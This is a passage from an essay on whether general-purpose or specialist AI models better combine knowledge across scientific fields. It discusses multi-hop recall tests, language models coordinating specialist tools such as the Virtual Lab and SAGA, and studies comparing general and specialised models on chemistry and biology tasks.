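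Models still combine facts much less reliably from memory than from the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the necessary facts, mixed with irrelevant ones, the models answered every two-hop question correctly. When they had to rely on memory, they answered only 37 to 64 per cent correctly, even though they knew each fact separately. With four or more hops from memory, they answered at most 12 per cent correctly.

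These results weaken the argument that knowledge from two fields must be in the same network. A specialist tool that returns its result as text puts that result in the prompt, where a language model can combine it most easily. An interface can therefore make a connection more likely even if it loses detail.

The tests don't allow written reasoning, which most models now use, so they understate what a model can do when someone asks it a question. The tests are more relevant to connections that nobody has asked about, because a model may never write down the linking fact. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could find such connections, because the questions specify which facts to combine, much as Gick and Holyoak gave students a hint to use the fortress story.

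### What coordinates the specialists

Several research systems already combine specialist tools, and a general-purpose language model usually directs them. Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described one, the Virtual Lab, in *Nature* in 2025. Its "principal investigator" holds meetings with other AI agents, including an immunologist and a machine-learning specialist, while a human researcher provides guidance. The group set out to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

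The agents chose specialist tools, including AlphaFold and the protein model ESM, and decided how to use them together. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) reports that the agents designed 92 nanobodies, and that laboratory tests confirmed two of them bound better to recent variants.

The Virtual Lab's team of specialists, including the principal investigator and the immunologist, was a single general model, GPT-4o, given different instructions for each role. The system combined modular tools with this central general model. *A Conceptual Framework for Human-AI Collaborative Genome Annotation* (2025) finds that multi-agent systems in biology often have a similar structure, with a planner or manager that assigns tasks.

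A system called SAGA gives its language models more freedom by letting them examine the designs produced so far and revise the goals for the next ones. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) reports that three of the 24 nanobodies SAGA designed for laboratory testing bound to their target. Choosing a better goal is a harder form of coordination than passing a result to the right tool, and a protein model seems unlikely to manage it.

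A coordinator may also have to settle disagreements between models. *From Benchmark to Bench* compares Boltz-2 with a model that evaluates molecules only by their chemistry. The two agreed on just one of four drug targets, and the public archive of protein structures already contained similar molecules for that target. Disagreement can be useful because it suggests that the models have learned different information. But a coordinator that receives only two conflicting numbers can't tell which is more reliable without information about each model's limitations.

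Some combinations work without an intelligent coordinator. Boltz-2 passes information from one stage to the next in a fixed order. *Boltzina* (2025) replaces one of these stages with an ordinary docking program and feeds the docking results into the stage that predicts binding. This works because people decided beforehand what each part should receive, as NASA's engineers did when they divided a robotic arm into separate contests. A general coordinator becomes useful when nobody knows in advance which tools a problem requires.

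The coordinator could be a person, as at InnoCentive, or a language model that knows a lot about biology and little about anything else. No published comparison shows how much breadth the Virtual Lab's coordinator needed. But any model that can read a problem in ordinary language and choose among unfamiliar tools is fairly general, so these systems are weak evidence that narrow models could manage by themselves.

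### General and specialist models on the same tasks

If one general model could match every specialist model, scientists would have less reason to join specialist models. Recent comparisons in chemistry disagree on whether general models do better. *MolRGen* (March 2026) reports that specialised machine-learning models beat every language model tested at predicting molecular properties, especially when the answer was a number rather than a category. By October, *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion using newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

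General models may have overtaken specialists in those months, but the two studies also compared them with different specialists. The October study used foundation models trained on molecules, and a general model that beats those might still lose to another kind of specialised method.

Broader models have also done well in other sciences. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a very large general scientific model that was trained on the same biological data as a specialist model, but with the data worded more fluently. The general model scored 78.14 on predicting how brightly proteins fluoresce, compared with 2.57 for the specialist, and 72.70 on identifying the reactions that enzymes catalyze, compared with 19.79. But the general model was much larger, so its size may explain more of the gap than its breadth does.

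*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests reasoning about experiments. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 per cent and the four science-specialised ones 25.0 per cent, but the comparison again does not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training. Most of the specialised models were also language models adapted to science, not narrow predictors like AlphaFold.

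Some developers now build one model for several sciences. SciReasoner, which covers chemistry, materials and biology, matched or beat specialist methods on 26 of 33 tasks, according to *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026). *S1-Omni* (2026) describes a compromise in which a shared central network connects to separate modules for outputs such as protein coordinates and spectra. Its developers argue that the shared network lets knowledge transfer between domains, while the specialised modules keep the answers physically plausible. Without them, a language model writing a protein's coordinates as text could easily place two atoms in the same spot.

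None of these comparisons isolates the effect of breadth. To do that, researchers would have to train two models of the same size on the same chemistry data, add other sciences to one and more chemistry to the other, and test both on problems whose solutions come from outside chemistry.
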